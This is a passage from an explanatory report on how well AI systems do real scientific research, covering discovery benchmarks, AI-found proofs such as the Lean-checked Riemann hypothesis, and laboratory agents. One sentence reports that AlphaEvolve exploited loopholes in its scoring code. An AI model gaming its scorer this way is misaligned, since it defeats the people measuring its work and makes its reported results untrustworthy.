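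### Questions and projects from the same research

Most comparisons pair a test in one area with a project in another. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) links the two much more closely. Experts divided research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They wrote or sampled 1,125 questions for these scenarios and also ran eight complete projects.

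GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but between 60% and 75% on the scenario questions, depending on the field. Its results varied even more within a field. In chemistry, it scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to available ingredients) but 23% on inferring a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. A single chemistry score would be a poor guide to its performance on either task. The drop from GPQA is less meaningful, because Song and colleagues deliberately included scenarios that even experts could hardly solve without tools.

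In the projects, a model proposed candidates, a simulator or other program evaluated them, and a fixed rule chose which to build on in the next round. Models' question scores often predicted their project results. Models that did well on questions about molecular properties and algebra also did well at improving molecules and finding equations that fit data. The models were weak on questions about condensed matter, and only DeepSeek-R1 beat a standard search algorithm on a project about interacting magnetic spins.

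Two projects broke the pattern in opposite directions. In one, the models were poor at predicting the properties of transition metal complexes, which are molecules with a metal atom at the centre. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, four leading models all failed the same 40% of the questions on this topic, and no question was answered correctly by all four. Yet three of them, including GPT-5, found the complex that an electric field distorts most easily among 1.37 million candidates, using fewer than 100 suggestions. A random search with as many suggestions would have had less than a 0.01% chance of finding it. The models didn't need exact knowledge because the simulator supplied the values, so they only had to guess which changes would help.

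In retrosynthesis, by contrast, the models scored high on the questions but struggled to produce valid routes with several steps, and they did not beat older specialised programs. Their routes often contained impossible molecules or reactions. Accumulated error probably explains part of this, since a model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes only 44% of five-step routes. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4o produced the best routes, even though it is much older than GPT-5 and averaged 49% on the scenario questions, compared with GPT-5's 66%.

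No model was consistently best across the eight projects. DeepSeek-R1 was sixth of 11 models on the questions but among the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped. Switching models would often have helped little on the hardest questions, because the leading models failed on the same ones. In physics and chemistry, the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios exceeded 0.8.

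These exceptions are good evidence that question scores can fail to predict performance on a particular project. They are weaker evidence about autonomous research, because people chose the problem, the set of candidates and the measure of success, so the projects mainly tested guided search. Song and colleagues also ran only some of the leading models on the projects, with one search method. They suggested that progress on discovery tasks was slowing, because GPT-5 was only slightly better than its predecessor o3. The rapid gains on FrontierPhysics in 2026 suggest that the slowdown, if there was one, did not last.

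### Predicting which advances will happen

Researchers have to guess which approaches will work before they spend months on one. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that reason well about science can also make these predictions. Its benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Models have to predict whether an advance will happen by a certain date, choose which of four approaches will achieve it, describe how they would achieve it, and predict when it will appear.

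The scores below are for advances published after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On the yes/no questions it scored 49.1%, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. Always answering no would have scored 57%. The dates GPT-5.4 predicted for advances were also 9.5 months too late on average. For example, it answered that no study would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without increasing their effects on the heart and breathing. It predicted the discovery for November 2029, but the study appeared in December 2025.

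The yes/no result may reflect the questions more than the models. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, even though it might have seen those papers. In the drug example, a careful pharmacologist could also have answered no, since any one very specific finding is unlikely to appear by a given month. When a finding appears depends on funding, staffing and journals as well as on whether the idea works.

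The questions about approaches are closer to the choices a researcher makes, and accuracy on them rose from 43% for Llama 3.3 to 79% for GPT-5.4. The gain was smaller when models had to propose an approach themselves. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, marks out of 10 rose from 2.9 to 6.2 for specificity and from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 for agreement with the approach that worked. The last mark is probably too harsh, because a proposal can differ from the published solution and still be good. Even so, judging GPT-5.4 by the detail of its proposals would overstate how much better it is than GPT-4o at finding the approach that worked.

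### The model and its scaffold

In a study of agents' success at scientific tasks, Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) attribute 41.4% of the explained variance (the differences in success that their analysis could account for) to the base model and only 1.5% to the scaffold. This supports using model scores to rank agents, since those scores would be of little use if research results depended mostly on the scaffold.

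However, a variance share depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. If the models range from weak to excellent but the scaffolds all work similarly, the scaffold's share will be small even if a very different scaffold would help a lot. Effects were larger in other experiments. For example, Kimi K2.7 did better on ASI-Bench in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved when given general research instructions.

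Those are large gains for an unchanged model, but new models have brought larger ones. With the same reasoning setting and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 4.2% of FrontierPhysics rollouts and GPT-6 Astra passed 19.6%. A laboratory that could make only one improvement would usually gain more by switching to the stronger model, unless its current scaffold was particularly bad.

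## New results in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics

The models that saturated mathematics benchmarks have also solved open problems. Between May and December 2026, AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture, settled the invariant subspace problem and, working with a human mathematician, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In most of these cases, people picked a famous problem, the model found the main idea and worked out the proof, and experts or a proof assistant checked it. Theoretical physics has fewer such results, and the largest is a mathematical theorem about a theory that physicists already used.

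### Earlier searches with an automatic scorer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known example of an earlier and more limited kind of discovery. A person gives it a starting program and a function that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the function scores each changed version, and the system bases its next proposals on the versions that scored best. It can test thousands of programs without anyone reading them.

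AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and that its faster version of one routine cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. In November 2025 a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao described trials of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on it in several. It was also good at finding loopholes in the scoring code, so the team had to write that code carefully.

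AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a more useful invention than most of the theorems that followed. But people chose the problem and decided how to measure success, so the system only had to search for a solution. It also needed a problem whose solutions a program could score, whereas most open questions in mathematics require a proof.

Language models' first contributions to such questions were modest. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, and a public website tracks which are still open. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 of them to "solved", according to Scientific American. Mostly the tools had found an already published solution, but in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input.

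### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with a spacing of one unit, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid does better. If five grid steps make one unit, a point has twelve partners, because 5² = 3² + 4² lets them lie in diagonal directions as well as straight ones, and there are about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances with still more partners, but the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the maximum would be

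n^(1+o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. According to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), the general-purpose reasoning model constructed an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Mathematicians including Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof. Will Sawin of Princeton then refined it to show that δ can be 0.014.

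The exponent is so small that for a billion points, n^0.014 is only about 1.3, and an ordinary grid may well have more pairs at any size one could draw. However, the conjecture concerned what happens as *n* grows without limit, where even a tiny fixed exponent eventually gives more pairs than any grid. The exact maximum is still unknown, and the best upper bound, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

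Several mathematicians used to exaggerated claims about AI took this one seriously. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called it the first autonomous AI result that excited him for its own sake. Gowers called it a milestone.

A second counterexample, in July, was much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this one, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches small regions, equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that a constant nonzero determinant always guarantees a polynomial inverse. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that has a constant nonzero determinant but no polynomial inverse. To confirm this, a computer algebra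 program only has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. The result was announced on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Tao's judgement that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the map.

### OpenAI's October release

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

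On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so the rate must depend heavily on which problems a company picks.

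Each result cost $100 to $1,000, by a very rough estimate. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A university would pay more than the cost of a full solution for a few months of one postdoctoral researcher's time. OpenAI reported that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so the successes do not seem to have been selected from thousands of attempts at each problem.

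Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. A more serious gap is that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts for the other 362 merely stated the problem, leaving the idea to the model, or mentioned a promising method.

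Some of the proofs apply known methods where nobody had thought of using them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a smooth geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over time. He recognised it in two of OpenAI's solutions, which he calls deeply creative, and says the problems they solve could hardly be further apart. The solutions are certainly new as products, but whether the approach is new is a matter of taste, because Sauer himself thinks that mathematicians mostly reapply a few tricks.

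### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the prime numbers. They thin out in a regular way, and a simple formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, defined for large enough *s* by

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extended from there to the complex numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, should lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If they do, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as it possibly could. Below a trillion, for example, the hypothesis guarantees an error of at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000, out of 37.6 billion primes.

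Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20, 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. The work took about six weeks. It began when Alpöge saw a variant of an old method in a determinant from OpenAI's October release, and it ended on November 16.

That method belongs to Sergei Stepanov, who used it on a simpler relative of the hypothesis about counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. Suppose there are N solutions, and someone builds a polynomial of degree D that is zero at every solution and touches zero there *m* times over. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so

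N ≤ D/m.

If a polynomial has degree 60 and each solution is a zero of multiplicity *m* = 3, there can be at most 20 solutions. The limit is this low mainly because the zeros are repeated. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the search towards the corresponding situation for the whole numbers. Claude then did much of the work. It proposed imitating multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it would chain about √X of these lifts together, or about a thousand for the primes below a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He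 had little experience with some of the functions used in the later argument, so he could not have carried out that part alone, at least not quickly.

Alpöge therefore chose the problem and the starting point, and Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and most of the technical work. His account is first-hand and unusually candid, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the dated timeline. The account can't show how much his guidance mattered. A weaker mathematician might have pointed Claude in the wrong direction, or Claude might have reached the result from a single prompt a few months later.

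In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed in an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says that Claude did raise a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for that result, so Claude had in effect chosen its own problem, though only as a by-product of the one it was given. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

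### How Lean checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as Lean code without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer checks took about a day, whereas a referee reading twenty pages a day would need 34 years.

They followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier. The first, which only people can answer, is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis itself, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

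The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function, for which the release supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. One clause is restricted to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Including 0 would have made the statement false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. An inequality that excludes too much can make a statement true but worthless.

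Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did. His third is whether the code proves the intended theorem rather than a similar one with an altered definition. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.

The remaining risk is that the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step. To rule that out, mathematicians ran the proof through separately written kernels. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these took less than half an hour. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both men used Claude to run the checks, but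 this matters little because the kernels determine the result and anyone can rerun them.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

### Invariant subspaces and minimum spanning trees

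In the next two cases, people seem to have contributed much less to the ideas. The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that generalise the matrices of ordinary algebra to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. Every matrix with complex entries has an invariant line through zero, as long as there are at least two dimensions. In infinitely many dimensions this can fail. For example, the rule that shifts a sequence one place along and puts a zero in front,

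(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …),

has no invariant line. It still has a larger invariant subspace, namely all sequences that begin with zero. For decades, mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space with the most familiar geometry, has some invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits an internal Claude model with the paper and the Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers with reading and confirming the work and improving the presentation. The audit rebuilt the proof from scratch and checked it with three proof kernels. It also confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians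 found counterexamples on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1980s, and a loosely worded statement could have been satisfied by one of those. The paper is only five pages long, so experts can study the construction directly.

The minimum spanning tree problem in computer science is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible road. A simple method considers the roads from cheapest to most expensive and builds each one unless it would close a loop. This gives the right answer, but the time needed to sort the roads grows faster than their number. Researchers wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time is at worst proportional to the number of roads. Bernard Chazelle came close in 2000 with a method whose running time includes an extra factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist.

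Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in November 2026. In a passage quoted on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Researchers have little reason to give away credit for such an important result, so their account is more persuasive than a company's announcement would be.

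Neither result is useful yet in the way AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results either. One is a faster Fourier transform, the calculation behind much of signal processing. It replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999. By that formula, the saving for a trillion data points would be less than one part in a trillion. Theorists care because many had thought the old factor might be unavoidable.

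### Theoretical physics

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei. Physicists have calculated with it for half a century, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically consistent in four-dimensional spacetime. The usual approach replaces spacetime with a grid, where every quantity is finite, and then shrinks the spacing towards zero. The hard part is proving that the results converge to a definite theory with the right properties. A $1 million Millennium Prize is offered for proving both that such a theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

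On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, the existence of the theory, for the pure case without matter. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also complain that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Tadeusz Bałaban, for instance, had taken the grid approach a long way in the 1980s. The complaint also bears on autonomy, because if earlier researchers had already supplied the strategy, the system carried out their programme rather than devising its own. In late November, the mass gap problem was still open.

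The theorem changes none of the theory's predictions and is best counted as mathematics. It could be stated precisely enough for a proof assistant, unlike most problems in physics.

A smaller result, from February 2026, is closer to the everyday work of theoretical physicists. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied collisions of gluons, the carriers of the strong force. A standard argument implies that, at the simplest level of approximation, one type of collision never happens. The physicists noticed that the argument fails for certain special arrangements of momenta, and worked out formulas by hand for up to six gluons, which quickly became very long. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then found a proof after about twelve hours, and the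 physicists checked the formula against known rules that any such formula must satisfy.

People chose the question and found the gap in the standard argument, which was arguably the most original step. The models did the guessing and proving, which the physicists already had good ways to check. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, so this account also comes partly from the developer.

### Who made the decisions

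Mathematics has no experiments, so the five research decisions need some adapting. In the table, the design is the strategy of a proof or search, and carrying it out means working through the details.

| Result | Problem | Idea | Design | Carrying out | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's results | People | System | People set the scoring, system searched | System | Scoring program, then people |
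| Unit distance | People | Model | Model | Model | Outside mathematicians |
| October release | People | Mostly model, as far as OpenAI discloses | Model | Model | Lean for 42%, people for the rest |
| Bound on zeta zeros | Model, as a by-product | Model, using earlier work | Model | Model | Anthropic's mathematicians and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean, with people vetting the statement |
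| Invariant subspaces | People | Claude | Claude | Claude | Anthropic's researchers and Lean |
| Minimum spanning trees | People | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, simplified by people | The three authors |
| Yang–Mills existence | People | OpenAI's system, using earlier human work | OpenAI's system | OpenAI's system | Proof checker and expert committee |
| Gluon formula | Physicists | Physicists, then GPT-5.2 Pro | Physicists and models | Physicists and models | Physicists |

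The middle columns have changed most since AlphaEvolve. People used to decide what a solution should look like and how to score it, whereas the models of late 2026 received a question and returned an argument. The first column has hardly changed, but "People" in that column covers very different amounts of work. Pasting a famous conjecture into a prompt is much less work than noticing a hole in a textbook argument, as the physicists did.

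### How many problems AI has solved

A list of solved problems can mislead, because companies announce the ones their models solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many have been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

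This method removes most of the cherry-picking, since mathematicians decided which problems to write about long before AI could solve them. Mentions measure attention more than difficulty or importance, though, so a problem in a crowded field will rank above an equally deep one that few people study. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it measures how fast mathematics is progressing and only indirectly how much of that progress is autonomous.

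djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a clever search might turn up without much understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, 78 out of 372. Since the two counts cover different sets of problems, the suspicion looks wrong.

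People had named the Riemann hypothesis as an important problem in advance. This is a strong reply to another suspicion, that AI succeeds on problems that suit it and people only afterwards call them important. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point. Until August, AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the Erdős problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) asked that month what was unusual about them. Forecasters had not foreseen the Riemann proof. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050.

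### Open problems as a benchmark

Epoch AI has tried to create a regular test for discoveries like these. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, each rated by how notable a solution would be. No solutions exist yet, but Epoch AI has a verifier for each problem that can check whether a proposed solution is correct.

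One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A 2 × 2 example has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). A computer can quickly check a proposed table of order 668 by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but nobody has found such a table or shown that none exists. Other problems involve finding curves with unusually many rational points.

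Contamination can't inflate a score on this benchmark because there is no answer to leak, and a solution contributes to mathematics regardless of what it shows about the model. In these respects the benchmark is as close to research as an automatically marked test can be. But it can only include problems whose solution is an object that a program can check. The Riemann hypothesis would not qualify in that form. Epoch AI also chooses the problems. A score of zero would be hard to interpret because some of the objects may not exist.

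Success rates on open problems vary so much that a single figure means little. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's rate on FrontierMath Erdős was about half that of the unreleased model behind the October results, and that model worked on a much larger and more varied set of problems.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Tao's main criticism is that mathematicians can learn little from a correct proof. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, he said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, whereas the theorem surprised nobody. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. According to Torres, he put a readable argument about the equations of fluid flow first and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, last.

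In April, Bessis (2026) had made a related argument in *The fall of the theorem economy*, following the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He came to regret it because his claim had removed the incentive for others to develop the theory around it. Several hundred AI proofs released on one day could remove that incentive across whole fields. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

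Aaronson has little patience with that complaint and imagines G. H. Hardy making it to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician whose unproved formulas others spent decades working on. But he shares the worry about understanding. He expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some practical, unless they are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

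Efforts to make the new proofs easier to understand have also begun sooner than one might expect. Five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. Its second version has 265 pages and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. The unit distance proof was short enough to read, and within days Sawin had built on it to improve the result.

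A written proof isn't always a reliable guide to the proof that the computer checked. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can be correct even if the written proof is faulty. The result also led to a dispute over credit. According to Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours but drew on earlier human research.

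Whether people understand a proof matters less for judging AI autonomy than it does to mathematicians. If people cannot follow a proof, the theorem is no less true and the system that found it is no less independent. But the result is harder to use, and people depend on AI for the next step.

### Carry-over where checking is cheap

In mathematics, test skill has carried over to research about as well as optimists hoped. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from a few per cent to near the maximum while models progressed from searching the literature to proving famous conjectures. Both improvements could simply reflect better models in general, but any wide gap between test skill and research skill would have shown up here, and none did.

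The success rate in the October release was low, so these results depended heavily on answers being quick to check. If each of the model's 4,000 answers had needed a week in a laboratory, a single team would have taken 77 years to test them. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test, while Williams thinks they may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

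The models also benefited from the work of mathematicians who, over centuries, have written down thousands of open problems, stated them exactly and argued about which ones matter. OpenAI could give 4,000 of these problems to a model because people had already chosen the research questions, whereas an engineer who wants a better battery has no such list to draw on.

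## Laboratory experiments and devices run by AI agents

Testing a new material or device takes physical work, whereas a computer can check a proof. By late 2026, agents could do much of this physical work on well-prepared equipment. They had tuned chemical reactions, operated robots and, in one case, designed, built and tested a circuit board. But no published case clearly shows an AI system proposing a new idea, running the physical test and judging the result correctly. The systems that proposed new ideas relied on people to run the experiments, while most of those that ran experiments worked with known reactions and standard devices.

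### Coscientist and A-Lab

Two papers published in *Nature* at the end of 2023 shaped much of the research that followed. One described Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon University system that ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold. It could use four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and run an experiment (Yanguas-Gil, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*). Its developers asked it to carry out two reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, chose from the available chemicals and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. When the program used a wrong command for the heating module, Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. Chemical analysis found the intended product in both mixtures.

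People chose the reactions and moved the plates by hand. Chemists have used both reactions since the 1970s, so the experiment showed that a language model could get a known procedure to work on a machine it had to learn to use from the manual. That was impressive in 2023, but closer to a teaching exercise than to research.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a self-driving laboratory for inorganic powders, in which robots mix ingredients, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Researchers gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make them, and another program revised the recipes that failed. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds (71%) in 17 days, and called them novel.

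Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues disputed this in 2024, concluding that A-Lab had not discovered any new material. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound in which two metals share the same positions at random, rather than the predicted compound, in which each metal has its own positions. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic analysis did not distinguish them reliably. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully.

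*Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper in 2026. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that "novel" now means new to the prediction platform rather than new to science. The correction also removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. A-Lab's robots ran for 17 days and made powders, so the evidence for automation still holds, but most of the evidence for discovery does not. A-Lab's weak point was judging from the results whether an experiment had found anything.

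### A language model against chemists

The most informative recent experiment compares a language model directly with specialists. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool looked for a mixture that produces hydrogen from water as fast as possible under artificial sunlight. They supplied 25 ingredients, including light-absorbing particles, a platinum salt and several surfactants (soap-like substances), and allowed up to ten in each mixture. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations in batches of 16.

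The language model chose the first 23 batches by itself. A team of chemists and the model then worked in separate branches, each choosing ten more batches, or 160 experiments, from the same starting results. The model did this twice. Including a partial rerun, the study included 912 experiments. The researchers then made the best mixture from each branch 15 times.

| Who chose the last ten batches | Different mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best mixture (µmol per hour) | Standard deviation |
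|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, first run | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, second run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists won, but the result is closer than the study's title suggests. Their 9-unit lead over the model's first run has a standard error of about 5, so it could be due to chance, but their lead over the second run is too large for that. The model had also done a good part of the chemists' work. The best mixture from its first 20 batches produced about 93 units in a separate test. The chemists improved on that by roughly 35%, and the model's own two runs improved on it by 26% and 11%.

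The chemists spent 34.65 person-hours reading results and working out 26 hypotheses. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the model spent about one hour reasoning. A laboratory with idle robots and busy chemists might reasonably accept a slightly worse catalyst to save the chemists' time.

Using the model without supervision would be risky because its errors were hard to see. It treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass, and so misjudged the platinum content of every mixture. It repeated this mistake in most of the restarts in which it attempted the calculation. Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12. In its first run against the chemists, the model found that a recipe with 1.25 mL of platinum solution worked best, but later failed to use this result and returned to an older recipe with 0.5 mL.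 The researchers rolled that run back and repeated its last four batches with a new prompt, but the best mixture stayed the same. In the second run, they restarted four batches after the analysis failed.

People also noticed from a split peak in the raw output that the instrument measuring hydrogen had become saturated. The model couldn't have detected this because it received only a number for the size of each peak. The researchers shortened the exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15 and told the model why.

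They could also see some mixtures change when they added the surfactant SDS, which led them to try two related surfactants that were not on the model's list. One of them raised output from 93 to 108 units, a gain about as large as the model achieved in its whole second run by adjusting the permitted ingredients. The comparison is rough because the tests were separate, but it shows how much the choice of ingredients can matter. The model was not allowed to order a new surfactant, so the study can't show whether it would have thought of one.

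The researchers also helped the model by giving it a folder of relevant papers. The model used the most important paper on these light-absorbing particles in all 20 restarts with the folder, but found it in only a quarter of the 20 restarts without. It proposed SDS, a key ingredient, in 14 of the restarts with the folder and 4 of those without, so the researchers' choice of papers contributed to that proposal.

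### Leaving the search to an optimiser

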